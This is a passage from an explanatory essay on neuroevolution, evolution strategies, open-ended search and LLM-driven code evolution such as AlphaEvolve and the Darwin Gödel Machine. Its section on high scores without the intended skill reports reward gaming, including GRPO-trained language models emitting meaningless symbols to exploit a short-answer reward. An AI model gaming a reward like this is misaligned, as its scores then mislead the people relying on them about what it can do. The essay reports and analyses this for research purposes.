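- θₜ is the list of all the parent's weights in round *t*.
- εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- σ sets the size of the mutations, so offspring *i* has the weights θₜ + σεᵢ.
- *F*ᵢ is the score of offspring *i*.
- *n* is the number of offspring, and the sum runs over all of them.
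- α is the learning rate, which sets how far the parent moves.

For example, a network with a single weight of 2 and a mutation size σ of 0.1 might have two offspring, with ε = 1 and ε = −1. Their weights are 2.1 and 1.9. If they score 5 and 3, the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its ε, is 5 − 3 = 2, and dividing by *n*σ = 0.2 gives 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the parent's weight rises by 0.1 to 2.1.

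The 10 in this example is also the slope of the score, which rose by 2 while the weight rose by 0.2. Evolution strategies therefore estimate the gradient from scores instead of calculating it directly, and *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) counts them among the gradient-based methods for this reason. They resemble natural selection only loosely, since no offspring survives and the next parent combines the results from all of them.

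The method's practical advantage was that many computers could share the work. If every computer knows which random numbers the others are using, they need to exchange only scores. Salimans and colleagues evolved a controller that made a simulated humanoid walk. This took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total.

Salimans and colleagues also evolved networks to play 51 Atari video games from the screen image, using 720 processors for about an hour per game. The networks did better than A3C, a leading gradient-based method of the time, on 23 games and worse on 28. In some games, mutated networks at first tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, so their scores carried little information. The researchers fixed this by changing how the networks processed their inputs, which made behaviour more sensitive to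 small changes in the image.

### How little one score reveals

Suppose a network has three weights, and the gradient of its score is (3, −1, 2). A small increase in the first, second or third weight then changes the score by 3, −1 or 2 times that increase, respectively. A mutation adds 0.1 to the first two weights and subtracts 0.1 from the third, so the score changes by 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. From this trial alone, nobody could tell that all three weights matter, or that the change to the first was an improvement.

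Each trial gives one equation with three unknowns, so recovering the gradient takes at least three different mutations and a score for the original network. A network with four million weights would need four million mutations, even if the scores contained no noise. Backpropagation computes all four million numbers in the gradient with one backward pass through the network. Salimans and colleagues estimated that skipping backpropagation saves about two-thirds of the computation in an episode. A trial with backpropagation therefore takes about as much computation as three without it, but can produce four million numbers instead of three.

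Gradient methods have a smaller advantage over evolution in video games than in predicting text. In predicting text, the right answer is known at every step, so backpropagation can calculate the gradient directly. In a game, gradient methods can calculate how each weight affects the network's choice of action, but they cannot work backwards through the game to find out how each action affected the final score. They have to estimate that from trials, as evolution does, which helps explain why evolution strategies could compete with them on Atari.

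Evolution strategies update a network's weights using an incomplete estimate of the gradient. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated how far each step moves the parent when the score changes in proportion to the weights. On average, the parent moves α in the useful direction and about α√((*d* − 1)/*N*) in directions that do not affect the score, where *d* is the number of weights and *N* the number of offspring. With four million weights and 1,000 offspring, the irrelevant movement is about 63 times the useful movement. Making the two equal would take about as many offspring as weights.

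Irrelevant changes to the weights do little harm if most directions of change hardly affect the score. Salimans and colleagues pointed out that the difficulty of a task matters more than the number of weights. Giving a simple model a second copy of every input, each with its own weight, doubles the number of weights but doesn't make the problem harder.

### A simple genetic algorithm on Atari

Such and colleagues at Uber AI Labs tested a genetic algorithm, which does not estimate a gradient. It kept a population of about 1,000 networks, each with more than four million weights. The highest-scoring networks became parents. To make each child, the program copied a randomly chosen parent and added small random numbers to all the weights. It also carried one top network unchanged into the next generation, and it did no crossbreeding.

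Storing 1,000 such networks in full would have taken a lot of memory. Instead, the program stored the random seed used to initialize each network and the seed for each later mutation, and rebuilt the weights from these. Each network took a few thousand bytes to describe.

Each run used a billion game frames and took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, or one hour on 720 processor cores. DQN, a gradient-based method that had made Atari a standard test, needed seven to ten days for 200 million frames. The scores on six of the 13 games show how much the ranking depended on the game (higher is better, also for the negative scores in Skiing):

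| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

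Random search generated many networks and kept the best. It beat DQN on Frostbite, Venture and Skiing, and in Frostbite one of its networks built an igloo through a long series of well-timed jumps, then went inside to collect the reward. In Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm's first generation already contained networks better than the final DQN result, before any selection. Some of these games were evidently easier than they had seemed from earlier results, so success at them is weaker evidence of evolution's power than it seems.

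Selection still helped, since the genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games and scored higher on every one when Such and colleagues ran it six times longer. It was much less suited to the walking humanoid, taking about 15 times as long as evolution strategies to reach a slightly worse result. Many researchers had assumed that an algorithm this simple would fail on networks with millions of weights. Its success on Atari weakens the argument that mutation and selection could not produce intelligence merely because a brain has so many connections to set.

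### Models with billions of weights

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution strategies to language models with half a billion to eight billion weights. Gradient descent had already trained these models on large amounts of text. Evolution strategies only fine-tuned them, which means adjusting them for a further task, but the fine-tuning changed all the weights and used only 30 offspring per round.

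The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised accuracy from 31.2 to 66.8 percent in a model with seven billion weights. Two gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO, which make a model's better answers more likely, reached between 52.8 and 55.1 percent. The smallest model went from 0.1 to 14.4 percent with evolution strategies and never got above 0.5 percent with the other methods.

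A later comparison did not reproduce this lead. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi and colleagues (2026) found GRPO slightly ahead, with evolution strategies within three to four percentage points. They thought differences in GRPO implementation, settings or evaluation might explain the disagreement.

They also reported that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies lost earlier abilities. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) suggests the cause is larger changes spread over more of the weights, as one would expect from so much irrelevant movement. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the forgetting experiment used a small training set, one model, one training task and one test of other abilities. The model may simply have fitted its few training examples too closely.

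Thirty offspring are enough, which is surprising because the formula gives about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for every useful one in a model with seven billion weights. When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 offspring in each round did worse than their parent for much of the run, yet the parent kept improving.

Their explanation is that large random changes damage a trained model, but damage all the offspring by nearly the same amount, because random changes to billions of weights are almost equal in overall size. The differences between the offspring's scores therefore indicate which directions are better. Averaging preserves this information and cancels much of the random movement. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, the parent moves about an eleventh as far as each offspring did. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the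 new parent is damaged only about 1/120 as much as each offspring. It still moves about half as far in the useful direction as a typical offspring moves forwards or backwards along it.

Natural selection cannot work like this. If all an animal's offspring are worse adapted than their parent, natural selection cannot average them into a new animal that continues the line. So the success of evolution strategies with billions of weights is weak evidence about what natural selection could do with a brain of that size.

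The method also fails if mutations make no difference to the score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculates how many offspring a round needs for at least one mutation to carry usable information. Below that number, adjusting the learning rate cannot help. The Avida populations that earned a reward only for EQU had a similar problem.

Evolving a language model from scratch is much harder than fine-tuning one. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made very large populations practical by simplifying the mutations. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights normally needs about 16.8 million random numbers per offspring. Their method, EGGROLL, can build the mutation by multiplying two lists of 4,096 numbers, so it stores only 8,192. Each mutation is then very restricted, but averaging over many offspring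 largely removes this restriction. For models with a billion weights, the method made training about a hundred times faster.

Sarkar and colleagues evolved a small language model that started from random weights and used only whole-number arithmetic, with up to 1,048,576 offspring per round. It reached 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text, where lower is better and guessing at random among all possible bytes gives 8. A different kind of network, trained with a basic form of gradient descent, reached 3.58. Both results are poor by current standards, since large language models trained by gradient descent need less than one bit per byte for ordinary English. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL on larger language models that had already had gradient-based training, and got results competitive with GRPO.

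### High scores without the intended skill

Stanley and Miikkulainen's harder pole-balancing task was meant to test whether a network could work out speeds it had not received. But a network can keep the poles up without doing so, by jerking the cart back and forth so quickly that they wiggle in the air. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had therefore introduced a different fitness function, which Stanley and Miikkulainen also used:

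*F* = 0.1*f*₁ + 0.9*f*₂

Here *f*₁ rewards keeping the poles up for longer. *f*₂ is zero for the first 100 steps. After that, it is higher when the cart and the long pole have stayed closer to rest at the centre over roughly the last 100 steps. Networks now lose most of their score for wiggling. The original score accurately measured the time until a pole fell, but that was not quite what the researchers wanted to know.

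Selecting for a score can also prevent the intended result. Such and colleagues placed a simulated robot in a maze and rewarded it for ending close to the goal, measured in a straight line. The genetic algorithm evolved networks that drove the robot into a dead end near the goal and kept it there, because getting out meant first moving further away. Evolution strategies did even worse, and two gradient-based methods also failed. The same genetic algorithm reached the goal when it used novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of closeness.

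Evolution sometimes exploits flaws in a reward less than reinforcement learning does. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model for short answers, models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols unless they were penalised for straying too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies produced no such answers, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour weights whose slightly altered copies also score well, and that a trick often stops working when the weights change. That would not prevent tricks that survive small changes. Sims's tall creatures, for example, would still have fallen over and scored well after almost any small change to their controllers.

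### Skill at one task and general intelligence

*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) observes that much of the research on neuroevolution still tests agents against fairly explicit objectives. Success then shows that mutation and selection can set a network's weights for that objective, but not that the skill would have evolved in a world where nobody was scoring it. A fitness function can also push a trait much further than survival would, with no benefit to the creature. PolyWorld, for example, produced spinning creatures when complexity itself was the score.

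The skills were also narrow. Such and colleagues evolved separate networks for each Atari game. In the harder pole-balancing task, the networks that NEAT produced all counted as solutions, but on average they could keep the poles up from only 286 of 625 starting positions. The fine-tuned language models can do far more, but most of that range comes from gradient descent on human writing.

Neuroevolution gives some support to Shulman and Bostrom's hope of saving computation, since selecting for one thing can be quick, at least when the score rises in small steps. But even the score for balancing two poles needed correcting, and nobody knows how to write a score that a network can raise only by becoming more generally intelligent.

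## Algorithms that generate their own challenges

Some researchers have tried to overcome the limits of set tasks with algorithms that have no fixed goal. These algorithms reward new behaviour, collect many different solutions, or generate harder problems as agents solve the existing ones.

### How a goal can mislead the search

Scoring closeness to a goal helps a search only if the intermediate steps also score well. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. You escape by first pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards. Researchers call a score deceptive if following it leads the search away from the steps needed to reach the goal.

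Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends came close to the goal. NEAT evolved the robot's neural network in three ways. One set of runs rewarded robots for ending near the goal, and another chose parents at random. The third used novelty search, which here rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. Its score is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

*x* is the place where the robot stopped, and the μᵢ are the *k* nearest stopping places of other robots, including archived robots from earlier in the search that stopped somewhere unusual for their time. The researchers used the squared distance. With *k* = 2, a robot in a crowded dead end, one unit from its nearest neighbour and two from the next, scores (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The first robot down an empty corridor, 10 and 12 units from its neighbours, scores (100 + 144)/2 = 122, even if the corridor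 leads away from the goal. As more robots stop there, the score falls and the search shifts to other places.

| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random. For the last row of the table, the walls were removed, so a robot could always stop somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and it learned nothing about mazes by doing so. Novelty search works when there are few easy ways to be different. It also depends on what the experimenter counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, opposite ends of the maze could count as the same,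 and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of progress toward it can guide the search. Intelligence would be an extreme case. Every bacterium would score the same on a test of reasoning, so selecting for high scores would not favor any of them. Similarly, when Avida rewarded only EQU, its programs had no simpler rewarded functions to build on.

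### Collecting many good solutions

Novelty search does not try to make a behaviour better once it has found it. Quality diversity algorithms look for many different solutions and improve each of them. A widely used one is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain with the example of designing fast robots of every height and weight:

1. The experimenter divides height and weight into ranges. Ten ranges of each give a map with 100 cells.
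2. The program generates some random designs, simulates them, and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. If two designs belong in the same cell, it keeps the faster one.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the design there.
4. It simulates the copy and finds the right cell for it, which may not be its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy goes in. Otherwise the program discards it.
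6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of time.

In MAP-Elites, a slow, heavy robot can survive because it competes only with robots of about the same size, and its descendants may later become the fastest light robots. Mouret and Clune saw such detours when they evolved networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. They traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found that it often ran through distant parts of the map. MAP-Elites also found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, even when they compared just the best network from each run.

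But the map has a fixed number of cells, and the task never changes. Once each cell holds a design that is about as good as possible, the search stops making progress.

### POET

An algorithm could avoid this by changing the problems as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did so with obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. Each course has its own neural network, which controls the walker there. POET starts with level ground and a random network, and creates new courses by mutating a short list of numbers:

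| Obstacle | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness of the ground | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

POET can mutate a course once its walker scores at least 200, which usually means the walker has reached the far end. It then tests up to 512 mutated courses and discards those on which the walker scores below 50, because they are too hard to learn from, or above 300, because they are too easy. Among the rest, it gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones. When more than 20 courses are active, it removes the oldest.

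Meanwhile, evolution strategies keep improving each walker on its own course. POET also periodically tests every walker on all the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a walker from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it replaces the current one.

In one run, the walker on level ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which was good enough there, and 3,000 further rounds of practice did not change it. POET put a copy on a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping but eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the level ground, where it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling one. When Wang and colleagues switched off such transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult class.

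The researchers then tried to solve some of POET's courses directly, using the same evolution strategies but starting from a new random network. A walker needed 230 points to count as successful. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling over lost them 100 points.

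Gradually raising the difficulty from level ground to the target course often worked for the easiest of the three classes of course that Wang and colleagues distinguished, but not for the harder two. As in Cicala and colleagues' experiment, an order that looked sensible was not good enough. Shulman and Bostrom's smooth series of tests therefore seems more realistic if an algorithm finds the order as it runs.

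However, the comparison favoured POET. The gradual method got as much computation as POET had spent on the line of ancestors that led to the target, but POET had also spent computation on all its other lines. The targets were also courses that POET had already solved, so the test cannot show how well it would do on a course that somebody else had chosen. POET's advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which intermediate courses would be useful.

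Each run lasted up to 25,200 rounds and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues noted that POET would eventually reach the maximum values in its list, and that some gaps would always be too wide to jump because the walker's body could not evolve.

### Enhanced POET

A year later Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced the list of obstacles with small neural networks that take a horizontal position and output the height of the ground there. NEAT evolves these networks, so the terrain can become more intricate as they grow, and in principle they could produce any landscape.

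The old measure of novelty compared the numbers in the list, so it no longer worked. The new measure compares how walkers rank on each course. A walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on level ground but first among tall stumps, which suggests that the stumps pose a different kind of problem. The program scores every past and present walker on a course and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. With three walkers, the ranks on one course might be (−0.5, 0, 0.5). If the walkers rank in the same order on a second course, the distance between the courses is 0, however different they look. If the order is reversed, the distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4.

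The researchers also made it harder for a visiting walker to take over a course. The visitor now had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after practice. This prevented many replacements that would have happened only by luck.

"Enhanced POET" measured progress by counting the courses that were new, neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far, and eventually solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In the enhanced version, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, although more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn. Each run of the enhanced version took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, around three and a half times as much processor time as the original.

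The improvement seems to have come from the richer terrain rather than the other changes. When Wang and colleagues tried the new measure of novelty with the old obstacles, POET needed 82 percent more computation to produce courses of the same variety and difficulty as before. The stricter transfers saved about a fifth of the computation but did not take POET any further. The new measure was still necessary because there was no other obvious way to compare terrains drawn by networks.

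The researchers again tested direct training, using evolution strategies and PPO, a gradient-based method, on 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. Both methods could solve early courses but none of the late ones. Training on ground that changed gradually from flat to its final shape also worked much less well than POET on the middle and late courses.

The walkers learned to cross ground that resembled a dried lava flow and to brace themselves before landing from a great height. But they tended to specialise in their own kind of course, and their networks had only about 2,700 weights and no memory. Wang and colleagues expected even the enhanced version to stop inventing new courses eventually, once it had produced everything the walker could physically cross. They attributed this limit to the obstacle courses rather than the algorithm.

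### XLand and AdA

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional world in which DeepMind researchers built a far more varied set of tasks for game-playing agents. XLand's landscapes consist of tiles and ramps, and its movable objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight.

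Stooke and colleagues counted more than 10^16 possible landscapes of nine by nine tiles and more than 10^37 two-player games. The actual variety is smaller. Fetching a yellow sphere and fetching a purple one count as different games but require the same skill, and the researchers assumed that colour makes almost no difference to how hard a game is.

The agents learned by reinforcement rather than by evolution. Training adjusted the weights of their networks to make rewarded actions more likely. But the program kept changing the tasks to suit what the agents could already do, and this worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

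The final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played in training. When it did not know how to reach a goal, it often moved objects around until it recognised that it had succeeded. It also used simple tools and sometimes cooperated. Stooke and colleagues describe these as generally useful habits rather than the best way to play any particular game.

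*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the successor, AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA trained in a version of XLand with hidden rules that an agent could find out only by experiment. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. This version had more than 10^40 possible tasks. The training pool contained 25 billion of them, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games.

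AdA got several attempts at each task. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory. The training program estimated how much AdA could still improve on each task and trained it on the tasks with the highest estimates. As AdA improved, the selected tasks became more complex, although the researchers had not designed the program to favour complexity. The program drew tasks from a pool that the researchers had generated beforehand, whereas POET made new ones by mutating good tasks.

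After 100 billion steps of training, AdA's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn a new task only by remembering its earlier attempts. It did better with more attempts on more than 80 percent of the test tasks. On 30 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, AdA improved with practice about as quickly as human players did. In one task, where combining the wrong objects led to a dead end, AdA tried different pairs, found the right one, and on later attempts collected it more efficiently.

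AdA could therefore learn to solve unfamiliar problems, which is a large part of general intelligence, but only problems made from XLand's parts. It failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations rarely came up in XLand.

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues judged that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attributed to a task space that was not rich enough and a network that was too small. AdA's own results support both explanations. It scored higher with a larger network, a longer memory, or a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. The larger pool helped a large network more than a small one. In a separate comparison, enlarging the network helped less when the landscapes and tasks were simple.

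### Whether larger worlds would be enough

These results fit the scale reading if scale includes the richness of the environment and the capacity of the agents, but not if it means computing power alone. The original POET ran out of new courses after about 20,000 of its 60,000 rounds. Hughes and colleagues likewise thought that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended if it had ten times as much computation and nothing else changed.

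For evolution to remain open-ended, a world has to keep requiring new abilities that its inhabitants can acquire. An unlimited number of possible environments doesn't guarantee this. Enhanced POET's networks could draw endlessly many landscapes, but a two-legged walker can cross only some of them, and many of those require the same gait.

These systems are weak evidence for or against the view that intelligence was hard to evolve. No obstacle course could have made POET's walkers intelligent, because their networks were too small and could not remember anything. AdA's success makes it less likely that learning quickly from experience requires an extraordinarily lucky design. But gradient descent found AdA's weights, and mutation and selection might not have found them.

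People had to enlarge these worlds each time, which suggests that the systems may lack an ingredient. Wang and colleagues changed how POET made its terrain, and DeepMind's researchers added the hidden rules to XLand. On Earth, living things create much of this variety themselves. Trees grew tall, and their leaves became food for any animal that could reach them. POET's walkers do not change their terrain, and although XLand's players can get in each other's way, they cannot invent a new kind of object or rule. If open-ended evolution requires organisms whose solutions become new problems for others, a larger fixed world will only delay the plateau.

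But that mechanism is not enough by itself, because Tierra's programs and JaxLife's agents also changed the conditions for one another, and neither system kept producing new abilities.

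## Evolution with language models making the mutations

In Tierra, Avida and POET, mutations were random, and most of them did harm or made no difference. Random mutation is especially bad at improving ordinary computer code. Suppose a program would work better with one extra line of ten characters. If there are 90 options for each character, there are about 3.5 × 10^19 possible lines, and getting half of the line right usually doesn't improve the program. A language model trained on vast amounts of human code may produce the right line within a few attempts.

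*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the use of language models for mutation to Evolution through Large Models, a method that Joel Lehman, who co-invented novelty search, developed with colleagues. In these systems, the model proposes a change to a program, a test scores the result, and an archive stores useful programs for further changes.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described the best-known of these systems, built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a fitness function. One cycle then goes as follows:

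1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with some other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of the existing code and the code to replace it. A fast model makes many proposals, and a slower, more capable one makes occasional better ones.
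4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, first on easy tests and then, if it does well, on harder ones.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which borrows from MAP-Elites so that different approaches survive.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of pairs of numbers, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method, which works for complex numbers, takes 48, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found it by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The program started as a standard gradient-based search, and 15 mutations changed how the search began, measured errors and explored.

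AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose mutations, improved on the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, and a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut training time by one percent.

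Novikov and colleagues tested what evolution contributed by giving the model the same initial program every time, instead of programs from earlier cycles. The results got worse on both tasks they tried. Results on the matrix task also got worse when a single small language model made all the mutations. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, but better mutations probably account for part of the reduction.

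### How much the search adds

A language model might find many of these answers with hardly any evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tried two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best. The second repeatedly gave the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and asked for new ones. With $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four problems, and the second on six.

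The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably for less money. It did far worse on another problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 592 to 593, and none of the three cheaper searches got past 438. Building on earlier programs evidently helps with some problems, but an elaborate rule for choosing which programs to build on often adds little.

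How people set up the problem mattered more. On a problem about functions and their frequencies, where a lower score is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. They call the open-endedness of present systems "confined" because these systems cannot change the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

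Progress on a fixed problem tends to stop. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four such systems. A typical run made a few large gains and then stopped improving. The best program was usually only six generations from the starting program on mathematical tasks, and four on programming contests. In Avida, by contrast, the lines of descent that led to EQU took at least 51 steps.

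About 30 percent of the lines of code a run added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Many late gains also came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned the numbers in them with a standard method, using 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, tuning did at least as well as the rest of the run.

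Language models can also be a poor source of variety. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a small language model mutate a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. There was no selection, so any loss of variety had to come from the mutations. They ran 150 of these chains, using 50 differently worded instructions. Most chains produced little that was new after 50 to 100 steps, and the typical chain visited about ten program structures, compared with about 143 for random mutation.

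Instructing the model to make "exploratory modifications" avoided most of this loss, and a model that reasoned before answering produced up to 225 structures, so the repetition is not inevitable. Gurkan and colleagues also compared only the programs' form, not their behavior, so most of the extra variety from random mutation may have been useless. But a system that relies on a language model for novelty can run short of it even while its mutations remain sensible.

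### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve improves programs, but the system that proposes the changes stays much the same. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

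Their system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. It starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round, it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring, though any agent in the archive can be chosen. The parent analyses records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and edits a copy of its own code to add it. The copy then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it still works well enough to edit code. Because agents improve themselves by editing code, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

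Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two tests. SWE-bench asks agents to fix problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. They also tried the best SWE-bench agent with language models that had played no part in its evolution:

| Test | Language model during the test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
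| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as during evolution | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, so it had not merely adapted to one test. Some of the apparent gain can still be luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during evolution, but only 30.7 percent on the full test.

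Both the archive and the self-improvement mattered. When the first agent made all the changes to later agents, progress soon tapered off. When each new agent had to build on the latest one, a bad change made further progress harder. With the full archive, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents. Some of the steps towards EQU in Avida were similarly harmful.

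The scores were still rising over the 80 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether they would keep rising in a longer run. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Evolution gave agents better tools for viewing and editing files, and had them make several attempts and choose the best. These changes made better use of the intelligence already in the language model, which evolution never changed.

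Later systems loosen other restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by measuring each agent together with its descendants, a group called a clade. This could help preserve an unimpressive agent with promising offspring. In hyperagents, the procedure for modifying agents can itself be modified. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls this kind of system fully open-ended and reports gains in more than one field. However, a system that can edit every part of itself could still run out of useful edits.

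### Lifelike worlds and competing programs

Artificial life researchers often guess at which rules to give a simulated world. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) automated this choice in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, using a vision-language model, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. Their method, ASAL, can search for a world whose pictures match a written description, for a varied collection of worlds, or for a world that keeps looking new.

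For the last of these, ASAL finds the closest match to each picture among all the earlier ones, and searches for rules that make these matches as weak as possible on average. A world that flashes between two patterns does badly because every later picture repeats an earlier one. Kumar and colleagues found new flocking patterns, new forms in Lenia, and grid worlds that they consider open-ended in the way that Conway's Game of Life is. A follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), had a second model propose a series of new targets for Lenia. But a pattern can score as new with a vision model even if nothing in it has reproduced or adapted.

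Language models can also help choose what an agent should learn next. A world with endless tasks contains many that are learnable but pointless. *OMNI* (2023) used models trained on human data to judge which tasks were interesting, and this worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was learning them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended this to environments written in code. Code can describe new objects and rules, which removes an important limit of POET, where only the ground could vary. But OMNI-EPIC still relies on human taste to decide which environments are worth keeping.

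In the Core War experiments, the challenges came from the evolving programs themselves. Core War is a game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and mutate warriors, and used MAP-Elites to select them.

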